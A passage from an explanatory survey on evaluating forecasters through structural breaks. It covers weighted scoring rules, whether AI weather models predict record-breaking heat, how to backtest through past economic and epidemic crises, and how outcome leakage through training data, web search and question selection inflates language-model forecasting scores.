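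The score stays proper because the weight now applies to thresholds rather than outcomes. For example, suppose inflation has a 90% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 9%, and $t$ is 5%. A forecaster who states those probabilities has an expected score of 0.36, compared with 0.40 for one certain of 2% and 3.60 for one certain of 9%. In the simulation, too, the extremist returned to last place under the threshold-weighted CRPS.

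However, the score hardly separated the perfect forecaster (0.018) from the one who knew only the long-run distribution (0.019), so an evaluator may need a great many cases to distinguish a good forecaster from an ignorant one. The score also can't distinguish forecasts that differ only below the threshold, which is a reason to report the ordinary CRPS beside it. It needs a full distribution, so an evaluator can't apply it to the far tail of TimesFM-3's forecasts, which stop at the 90th percentile.

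### The dispute over record-breaking weather

The question of whether AI weather models can forecast unprecedented weather is a good test of these ideas, because the answer has depended heavily on how researchers chose and scored the events. There isn't much evidence. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review from November 2026, covers 73 studies, but only a handful explicitly address record-breaking events.

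*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared several AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics model. All the models were deterministic, giving a single value for each place and time. For each land grid cell and calendar month, the team took the heat, cold and wind records for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. In 2020, the main test year, ERA5 contained 162,751 new heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each cell and time separately.

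Over all cases in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, but on the record-breaking cases alone, HRES did better at almost every lead time (the interval between the forecast and the weather it predicts). The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and the errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), a team member said that for the most extreme events physics-based models "remain indispensable".

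The main comparison selects on the outcome. The team discusses this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, and reports several checks, including one restricted to cases in which both HRES and an AI model had forecast a record. HRES did better there too, though on a much smaller set of events.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that deterministic AI models and HRES produce different kinds of forecast. Deterministic AI models are trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of all the weather that might follow. HRES is a single simulation of what the atmosphere might do. An average is less extreme than many of the possible outcomes, so the AI models' forecasts will look too moderate on record days even if they contain as much information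 as HRES's.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that outcomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a forecast has the same spread and a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome. Multiplying every forecast by 0.8 leaves its information unchanged and reduces its average squared error from 0.40 to 0.36. But when the outcome is 3, the average squared error nearly doubles, from 0.72 to 1.40. The shrunken forecast is better overall but worse on the extremes, much like the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested. On average, it falls short by 1.08 when the outcome is 3 and by 1.44 when the outcome is 4. A good forecast of the average would therefore produce underestimates that grow with the size of the record, as *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also argues. Such underestimates don't establish whether the models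 can extrapolate.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then scored the same forecasts in several ways in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared 2022 forecasts from HRES and three deterministic AI models, and counted each model's misses and false alarms. The results for heat records are below.

| Model | Heat records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
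|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES catches more heat records partly because it predicts about one and a half times as many as occur. When the team scored only the observed records, HRES generally did best. When they scored all the cases, using a squared error weighted towards values beyond the record, HRES did worse than every AI model at longer lead times. That score is also biased, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from information and found that the models' forecasts were roughly equally informative about coming extremes and differed mainly in calibration.

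An earlier study by some of the same researchers was more favourable to AI. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) statistically converted each model's single values into the best probability distributions they could support, then applied the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time in 2020. The conversion used the test outcomes, so these scores show how well the forecasts could perform after an ideal correction, not how well they would have performed for a user at the time.

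Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles. They tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and Google's WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They took the record for each grid cell, month and hour from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 and scored every case, whether or not it broke the record. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave similar results.

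The study's most striking figure, the share of heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member, also selects on the outcome because it covers only the records that occurred. That share was 39 to 45% for the physics ensemble, depending on lead time, and 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2, which was helped a little by having 64 members to the physics ensemble's 50. An ensemble can reduce its share of missed records simply by spreading its members more widely. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to between 9 and 16%, as good as WeatherNext 2, but the corrected ensemble predicted heat records too often and had a worse Brier score than either AI system. The Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS are therefore better evidence for the AI systems than the missed records are.

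The results also depend on which temperatures are treated as true. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and the two datasets agree on only 317,268. Against ERA5, much of the AI systems' advantage disappeared, and at some lead times the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records. When the team used observations from 5,778 weather stations instead, the AI systems again did better, but by a smaller margin. They missed 50 to 52% of the station records entirely, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble.

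Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind, with four AI ensembles and records that ran up to 2021. All four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records two days ahead, as measured by the threshold-weighted CRPS against ERA5. On wind records, three did better than the physics ensemble by 16 to 19% and the fourth did 29% worse. Two of those three were nearly 20% worse than the physics ensemble on wind in general, which the weighted score could not show.

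They also found that, two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records came from cases in which no record fell. WeatherNext 2 raised fewer false alarms but was hardly any better at forecasting the records that did fall. Users of a warning system need it to avoid false alarms, but that isn't what most people have in mind when they ask whether AI can foresee unprecedented heat. The team had only 28 cases of heat far beyond the old record, some probably from the same heatwave.

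All these results come from very few years. Zhang and colleagues used 2018 and 2020, while Wessel and colleagues used only 2022 and looked only at heat. ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble, so the comparison doesn't cover its current version.

It also matters whether developers had already used the test year to train or design the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, developers had fine-tuned the operational version of GraphCast on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, 2020. This should have helped GraphCast, yet HRES still did better on the records. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the WeatherNext 2 forecasts for 2022 came from a version trained on data up to 2021. But the developers' paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), reports that they evaluated the model on 2022 while designing it, so they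 may have chosen a design that happens to suit that year.

The evidence favours the AI ensembles on heat records, although the size of their lead is uncertain and the results for wind are mixed. The original finding still matters to anyone who uses a deterministic AI model without correction, because its forecasts will be too mild on record days. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic models.

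### Why a weather record is not a structural break

Some weather records would be set even in a stable climate. After 41 years of history, each calendar month would have a 1 in 42 chance of setting a new high, and if the months were independent, about a quarter of all places would set at least one such record in a year. In the data from *Towards Fair Comparisons*, 34% of grid points set a monthly heat record in 2020 and 7% set a monthly cold record. A warming climate would be expected to produce this imbalance, but many of the heat records would probably have occurred without warming.

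Warming amounts to a structural break for a forecaster that relies on the historical frequency of hot days, because that frequency has changed. It's much less of one for a weather model, because the same physical laws govern how weather develops on a record-hot day as on any other.

A weather model may also have seen similar conditions somewhere else. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, uses the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. GraphCast predicted that rainfall well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the event resembled past extremes in other regions. Experience from one region is a reliable guide to another because air follows the same physics everywhere. A forecaster that applies one country's experience of high inflation to another can't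 be sure that the two economies will behave the same way.

Success on weather records is therefore evidence about tail events, but not much evidence about how a machine forecaster would perform if the process itself changed. A change in how meteorologists estimate the temperature comes closer to a break, because it alters the relationship between what a model learned and what it has to predict. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested three AI ensembles that were trained only on ERA5. Their two-day temperature forecasts were better than the physics ensemble's when scored against ERA5, but 43 to 61% worse when scored against ECMWF's operational analyses. Part of that reversal occurs because the physics ensemble has an advantage when the reference comes from its own forecasting centre. WeatherNext 2, which its developers had fine-tuned on the operational analyses, was still 31% better than the physics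 ensemble when scored against them.

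## Running a backtest through a past crisis

To run a backtest, an evaluator picks a past date (the as-of date), gives the forecaster only the information available by then, and asks about later events whose outcomes are now known. This is often the only practical test for structural breaks, because a live test has to wait for the next crisis. But the evaluator makes many choices while knowing how things turned out, and each can make a forecaster look better than it is. It's safest to settle them all before any model makes a forecast.

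### Choosing the crises

The first step is to choose and register the list of crises. Out of ten crises, two equally good models will often win at least four each, so an evaluator who picks the list after seeing the results can find several that all favor whichever model they prefer. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* is a good precedent for preventing this. The researchers deposited their protocol in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before thirteen teams began forecasting the second wave. Those teams were forecasting live, whereas someone designing a backtest already knows how each crisis ended. Registering the list therefore won't remove hindsight from it, but it stops anyone from fitting the list to the results.

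The list should cover several kinds of crisis, because a habit that helps in one can hurt in another. A forecaster that learned from 2008 to expect slow recoveries would have done badly in the summer of 2020, when output rebounded. The list also needs false alarms, and a selection rule based only on what people knew beforehand should pick up both members of pairs like these:

| Kind | Crisis | Similar alarm that passed |
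|---|---|---|
| Financial | Failure of Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Near-failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 |
| Epidemic | COVID-19, early 2020 | Flu pandemic, 2009 |
| War | Russian troops near Ukraine, early 2022 | Russian troops near Ukraine, spring 2021 |
| Policy | US import tariffs, April 2025 | US threat of tariffs on Mexico, suspended in June 2019 |

A forecaster that always assumes a troop build-up is a bluff would correctly predict that Russia would not launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2021, but would miss the invasion in 2022. A backtest needs to include both years to distinguish that fixed assumption from judgement.

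### Setting the as-of dates

The backtest needs as-of dates before, at and after the turn to test whether a forecaster allowed for a break, how soon it detected the break and how well it adapted. But the date of the turn is known only afterwards, and a false alarm has no turn. The evaluator can avoid both problems by using monthly dates from a year before the alarm to a year after it for every episode, and sorting them into before and after the turn only when reporting the results.

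A backtest with a single as-of date can produce almost any result, as economists' record on recessions shows. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted a year as a recession if output fell, which gave 153 recession years and 1,153 others. The private-sector forecasts below are averages across forecasters in each country.

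| When economists made the forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

An evaluator would report that economists catch 77% of recessions if they looked only at the October forecasts for the current year, but 3% if they looked only at the earliest forecasts. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical to those of private economists.

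The figure of 5 out of 153 makes the forecasts look worse than they were. An and colleagues counted a recession as forecast only if the average prediction was below zero. A forecaster who expects 3% growth, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, gives falling output a 12% chance, which is about how often recessions occurred in these data. So a perfectly calibrated forecaster could predict positive growth every year. The last column also exaggerates economists' optimism because it includes only years that turned out to be recessions.

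Economists' forecast revisions provide better evidence of sluggishness. Between April and October of the year before a recession, economists cut their forecasts in 134 of 153 cases, but by too little. In ordinary years, too, one revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction, which wouldn't happen if forecasters made full use of new information. An and colleagues found a similar lag in booms, when forecasts stayed too low, so economists' errors weren't simply due to optimism.

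When testing a machine forecaster on recessions, an evaluator would do better to ask for the probability of falling output at each date. The answers would show whether the forecaster put the risk at 12% or 40%, even if its central forecast was for growth in both cases.

### Supplying the data of the day

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of a figure, known as the first print, and then revise it, often for years. A vintage is the version of a dataset that existed on a particular date. According to *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026), revisions to GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. They can be much larger in a crisis. In January 2009, the first print showed US output falling at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008, and later revisions put the fall at more than 8%. A backtest that uses the later vintage gives the forecaster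 information about the depth of the crisis that nobody had at the time.

The survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns that tests using the latest vintage of the data may exaggerate how well a model would have performed at the time. This is fairly easy to avoid for US data, because the Federal Reserve Banks of St. Louis and Philadelphia archive old vintages. The archives also show which figures had not yet been published on a given date. In mid-April, for example, some monthly series run to March and others only to February. Filling in the missing March figures would give the forecaster several weeks' extra warning.

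Even the correct vintage mixes older figures that have been revised many times with new ones that haven't been revised at all. A model trained on it therefore learns mostly from revised figures but has to forecast from an unrevised one. *Forecasting* describes how to avoid this mismatch by training the model on figures as they stood when they were new.

Labels in a backtest, like numbers, should be limited to those available at the time. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when recessions begin and end. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, note that it publishes the dates about a year late. A model that takes "the economy is in recession" as an input in February 2008 uses information that nobody had then. When Kotchoni and Stevanovic replayed the 2008 recession, they estimated their model only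 on data up to the last turning point the committee had announced before that recession.

The evaluator must also decide which version of the outcome to score against. Carriero and colleagues use the figure published about six months after the month being forecast. First releases are noisy, and the latest figures may include revisions that have little to do with the forecast. Any of these versions is defensible as long as the evaluator chooses it in advance.

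Epidemic data have the same problem. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examines a Google system whose backtest appeared to beat the official ensemble of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combined forecasts that teams had submitted live. The Google system used corrected data, while the CDC ensemble relied on what hospitals and health departments had reported when the forecasts were made. In the nine cases with the largest corrections to the latest data point, the unreliable figures clearly caused errors in the ensemble's forecasts. The researchers also divided the forecasts into five groups by the size of the later correction and compared the two systems within each group. Any evaluator with access to earlier versions of the data can do the same. If a forecaster's lead grows with the size of the correction, some of the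 lead probably comes from better data.

A forecaster can still be good even if its backtest was unfair. A revised version of Google's system later competed live in the 2025/26 season and ranked first for all three diseases in the contest.

### Why language models are harder to replay

Economists usually test a model in what they call pseudo-real time. They train it on data up to a given month, make a forecast, add the next month's data, train it again, and repeat. Each forecast date therefore has its own version of the model, trained only on data up to that date.

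Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, explain why this kind of backtest fails for language models. Developers train a large language model on text that runs almost to the present, then fix its parameters. Retraining it for every month since 2005 would cost too much, so evaluators usually give today's model the old statistics and tell it to ignore everything later.

A backtest through a past crisis can go wrong in two ways. The model may use information about later events from its training text, which is lookahead bias. It may also have far more background on the past crisis than it will have on the next one. Its training text covers 2008 in depth, including policy decisions and the arguments of the day, but contains nothing about the months after the model's release. Eliseev and Seleznev call this second problem context bias, and it can make a backtest too favourable even if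 the model has no information about the outcome. News searches help only if they find as much about the new crisis as the training text contained about the old one.

Both biases are likely to be worst during crises. Eliseev and Seleznev gave three language models identical economic statistics, dated either correctly or as if they came from 2030. The false date changed all three models' forecasts, most noticeably around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

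### The Federal Reserve's recall study

A backtest on economic data also depends on what information the model treats as known on a given day. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) studies this using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The model had no access to search and received each question ten times.

The model recalled some history very well. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for quarterly unemployment and 0.15 for inflation. For GDP growth, its typical error was 1.07 points, because it missed many of the quarterly swings.

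Crane and colleagues then asked for the first print of GDP growth and, separately, for the fully revised figure. They calculated which mixture of the two published series best matched the answers for 1980 to 2019:

| Question | Weight on the first print | Weight on the revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| What was the first print? | 66% | 34% |
| What is the fully revised figure? | 41% | 59% |

So when the model plays the part of a forecaster in 2008, its picture of the economy is already partly corrected.

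The team also checked whether the model's estimates reflected data from later quarters. It measured each quarter's surprise as the gap between actual growth and what the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey, had predicted one quarter earlier. A surprise in the next quarter shouldn't affect an estimate of growth in this one, especially as the prompt told the model not to use later data. Yet for each point by which growth beat the survey, the model's estimate for the previous quarter was 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 points higher in 1990–2024, leaving out 2020. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on revisions, and Crane and colleagues call it preliminary. The effect appeared only after the team controlled for past growth and the survey's expectation, and it wasn't significant over the whole of 1960–2024.

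The last experiment tested whether the model knew when data was released. For every day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the model was told that it was 5pm and asked for the latest month of data available for each of 13 monthly series, including consumer prices, unemployment and housing starts. A series failed on a given day if more than half of the answers named data that hadn't come out yet. Each series failed on less than 7% of days, but they failed on different days, so at least one failed on 20.2% of days. In January 2015, for example, the jobs report came out on the 9th, a week later than usual, and before then the model's answers treated it as already out.

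The opposite mistake, overlooking data that had already been published, was more common. Prompting the model to be less cautious improved its accuracy on construction spending but reduced it on consumer prices, where more answers named data that had not yet been published.

Newer models may have memorized both release dates and outcomes better. It therefore makes sense to put the whole data vintage in the prompt instead of relying on the model's memory. This corrects the starting data, but the model has still been trained on what happened next.

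A believable score does not show that a backtest is free of later information, either. When Crane and colleagues asked the model for forecasts from 1995 to 2019, its errors were about as large as those of the professional survey, and often somewhat smaller. They suspect that the model used later information but remembered it too vaguely to be suspiciously accurate, so the two faults partly cancelled out.

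### Models that really do stop at the date

An evaluator can retrain a small model for every forecast date. Carriero and colleagues did this with MACROCAST, which has only a million parameters. They first trained it on artificial series, to keep real history out of its training data. Then, for each vintage, they fitted standard econometric models to the data available at the time, generated more artificial series from those models, and trained MACROCAST on them for about nine minutes. Over 1999–2024 it matched or beat Chronos-2, a model more than a hundred times larger whose training data may have included the outcomes.

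Carriero and colleagues, however, left out all forecasts for January to June 2020 so that the pandemic wouldn't distort the comparison. That is reasonable for ranking models for ordinary use, but it removes the most extreme episode in the sample. The test, despite its unusually careful data handling, therefore can't show how well the model would have forecast during the lockdowns. By contrast, *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* tests models on COVID-19 cases from June 2020 to December 2022 after training them without any COVID-19 data, as though the disease were new.

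The choice of language models is more limited. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces a series of small models, one of which was trained only on text up to 1999, so its training data contains nothing about the 2008 crisis. *DatedGPT* (2026) also trains a separate model for each year. The largest effort so far is *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026), which released year-end versions for 2013 to 2024 with up to 4 billion parameters.

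Kelly and colleagues' results are less encouraging than their conclusion that removing later text reduces performance very little. Their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size and 58.5% for a Gemma model with a quarter of the parameters. It can read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, perhaps three or four pages, which isn't much for following a crisis. The series starts in 2013, so it can replay the 2020 crisis but not the 2008 one.

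These models give a cautious lower bound on how well AI can forecast through a crisis. If one of them handles a past crisis well using only documents from the time, its success isn't due to leaked knowledge. A failure, however, is weak evidence about the much stronger systems that people use. A backtest of those stronger systems is only as reliable as its checks for leaked answers.

### Horizons that cross the turn

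Short horizons rarely span a break, even in a backtest built around one. If a forecaster makes one-week and four-week forecasts every week for a year that contains one break, only one of the 52 one-week forecasts will span it, compared with four of the four-week forecasts. The horizons should be the same at every as-of date, including those around false alarms. Otherwise the forecaster could guess from a question's horizon that something is about to happen.

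Longer horizons also make the comparison with a baseline more informative. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of weekly deaths in the United States. Errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead, but 19 models beat the "no change" baseline at four weeks and only 11 did at one week. Deaths don't change much in a week, so repeating the last figure is hard to improve on.

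### Baselines, including one that adapts

Every backtest should include a "no change" forecast with a spread as well as a central value. The baseline for COVID-19 forecasts, for example, repeated the latest weekly count and based its margins of error on past weekly changes.

The backtest also needs a baseline that adapts quickly. Without one, an evaluator may credit a machine forecaster with understanding a break when it has merely followed the latest data. Exponential smoothing is a simple choice. It keeps an estimate $\ell$ of the current level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation $y$:

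$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1}) .$$

If the level jumps by 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the smoothing rule's estimate is off by 5 after one observation and by 1.25 after three. The average of the previous 100 months, updated with the same three observations, would still be off by about 9.7. A sophisticated model can therefore be much more accurate than that average after a break and still be less accurate than the smoothing rule. The evaluator has to choose $\alpha$ using data from before the crisis, since the best value in hindsight depends on how large and lasting the break was.

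In an epidemic, a better adaptive baseline might continue last week's growth rate. If cases double from 100 to 200, "no change" predicts 200 for next week and the growth rule predicts 400. The growth rule does well during a surge but overshoots badly at the peak, so both baselines are worth including.

A language model that beats a "no change" forecast in a recession adds little if it loses to a stronger simple model. Kotchoni and Stevanovic add an estimated probability of recession to a basic growth model, and they estimate that probability well from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates alone. In a real-time test covering 1981 to 2016, their forecasts of GDP growth during recessions were up to 30% more accurate than those of the best nonlinear alternative they tried.

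### What happened to the COVID-19 forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and university researchers set up in April 2020, collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams. Because the teams submitted them live, the archive avoids leakage and revised inputs. Evaluators have compared the forecasts using the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from a limited set of quantiles.

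The Hub's combined forecast of deaths did well overall. Cramer and colleagues report that between April 2020 and October 2021, its error was 39% below the baseline's and its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. But in several waves they examined closely, the models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some states, including Florida and North Dakota, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes during a wave.

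Forecasts of cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9.7 million of them. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. Teams were also slow to recognise peaks, and predicted further increases more often for peak weeks than for weeks when cases were rising. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread, and the last set it posted had the worst scores.

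Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, so forecasters could use case counts as a warning. The usual health data contained no similar warning for cases. A backtest limited to slow-moving quantities, such as deaths or unemployment, can therefore make a forecaster seem better at anticipating turns than it is.

The baseline, which forecasts no change, is bound to be wrong while cases are rising or falling quickly, yet it beat most teams in those phases. Lopez and colleagues explain that it won only because its prediction intervals were wider. The teams usually had a better idea of what was happening but were overconfident.

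Some of the failure at surges comes from selecting on the outcome, since Lopez and colleagues used later estimates of how fast the virus was spreading to sort weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. But this selection can't explain the teams' overconfidence across all weeks. Only one team's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at national, state and county level, and some contained as few as 23%.

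A new backtest could avoid the difficulty by sorting forecasts by how much cases grew in the two weeks before each as-of date, which forecasters could see at the time. It should also require every forecaster to answer on every date. LNQ-ens1, the one team with good intervals, had the best record on most measures, but it stopped submitting in June 2021 and never had to forecast Delta or Omicron.

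## Finding and measuring leaked answers

The teams that forecast COVID-19 in 2020 could not have known how each wave would end, but a language model given the same questions today may have learned the outcomes from its training data. Training data is one of several routes by which outcomes can reach a backtested forecaster, and blocking one route leaves the others open.

### How the answer gets in

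Training text can reveal an outcome without containing the test question, for example through an article about the consequences. Telling the model to ignore later events helps only partly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use nothing later than 1 January 2023. They tested them on about 200 questions that resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 that resolved after all of them. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions overall, but 91% in business and only 33% in politics and geopolitics. If knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, as Li and colleagues suspect, the instruction will work worst on crises.

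Reading a model's reasoning doesn't establish whether it used leaked answers either. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning obeyed the date limit, yet these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions than other models did. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a starting point, and answered 4%. Nothing in that argument breaks the date limit, and the lower answer could come from either good judgement or memory.

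Web searches return later information even when the evaluator sets a date limit. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade how much later information each page contained. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong hint about the answer, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%.

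Old pages leak later information mainly because people keep editing them. One missile database dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar with news of a North Korean launch in December 2023, and a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO. The absence of an event can also reveal an answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

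About 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. Older pages have had more time to change, so the rate would probably be even higher in a backtest of the 2008 crisis.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions for which at least one page gave away the answer. A language model had an average Brier score of 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with strongly leaking pages, so nearly all the apparent benefit of search came from leaks. The effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller, because the team chose only questions with leaks.

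Search rankings can reveal later events even when nobody has edited the pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently. Wuhan is a city of millions, and few people outside it had reason to care about the institute before COVID-19. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 similarly brought up US politics. Later events probably changed the rankings, though nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 to prove it. Deleting pages with late information won't help, since the pages themselves may contain none. Paleka and colleagues suggest plain keyword matching or older ranking models, but these would probably also find worse evidence.

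The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an evaluator used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had already resolved, the answer had to be No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

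Questions that researchers write from old news stories leak their answers more, because news mostly reports things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would think to ask this unless a body had been found there. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions.

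A crisis backtest can easily have the same flaw. If it includes a question about whether Lehman Brothers will fail in September 2008 but none about any other bank, the choice of bank hints at the answer. The evaluator should ask about every bank on a list from that time. Paleka and colleagues also recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

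A model's real cutoff may be later than the stated one. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that answers may be out of date, and the stated date may cover only the main training run, not later tuning. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They caution that this isn't proof, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October and the model might have guessed the date. A company's hidden instructions to its chatbot can also contain recent facts. The model's release date is a safer cutoff, if the company hasn't changed the model or its instructions since.

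Revised statistics can carry later information as well, even if the model and the search are clean.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the evaluator suspects that it remembers the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison can't detect leakage.

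They collected 1,646 resolved market questions from ForecastBench and tested five leading models without search. For each model they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so it could not have seen any of the outcomes. They then split the questions by date and measured how far the model beat the crowd in each half. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. An auditor who took this gap as evidence of leakage would have wrongly flagged all four models.

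This happens because a model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff, such as who holds office and which negotiations are under way, and this knowledge becomes outdated. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, from March to July 2026, every gap became small and statistically insignificant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap had depended mostly on the length of the test period.

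They also prove that more questions wouldn't help. Write $m$ for the model's measured loss at a given date, $m_0$ for the loss it would have without any leaked answers, and $L$ for the improvement due to leakage:

$$m = m_0 - L .$$

Leakage $L$ is zero after the cutoff, but on questions from before it the evaluator observes only the measured score $m$. If the measured Brier score is 0.10, the honest score could be 0.10 with no leakage or 0.25 with leakage of 0.15. Without outside information, the leakage in this example could be anything from 0 to 0.90. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a model is free of leakage, because leakage may be hiding poor forecasts on the older questions.

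This weakens the main result of Li and colleagues, which compares questions from before and after the cutoff. They checked that human forecasters found both sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but those people could read current news, whereas the models' knowledge was stale. Better evidence comes from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose scores suddenly got worse at their own cutoffs (September 2024 and January 2025, respectively), because stale knowledge should worsen scores gradually.

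### How much a leaked answer is worth

Zhang and Stadie derive a simple formula for the effect of a leak on one question. Let $h$ be the probability that the model would honestly have given, $y$ the outcome (1 or 0), and $w$ the share of the answer that the model has absorbed. They assume that the leak moves the forecast that share of the way to the outcome:

$$p = (1-w)h + wy .$$

Subtracting $y$ from both sides gives

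$$p-y = (1-w)(h-y) .$$

The leak therefore shrinks the error by a factor of $1-w$, and the Brier score by the square of that factor. If $b=(h-y)^2$ is the honest Brier score, the inflation is

$$b-(1-w)^2b = b(2w-w^2) .$$

With $w=0.3$, the term in brackets is $0.6-0.09=0.51$, so a model that has absorbed 30% of the answer gets 51% of the benefit of knowing it completely. With $w=0.5$, it gets 75%. Even a faint memory of the answer matters because the squared error falls fastest at first.

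| Question | Honest forecast | Forecast after the leak | Honest Brier score | Gain from the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis that happened | 10% | 37% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Calm question, event did not happen | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0025 | 0.001 |

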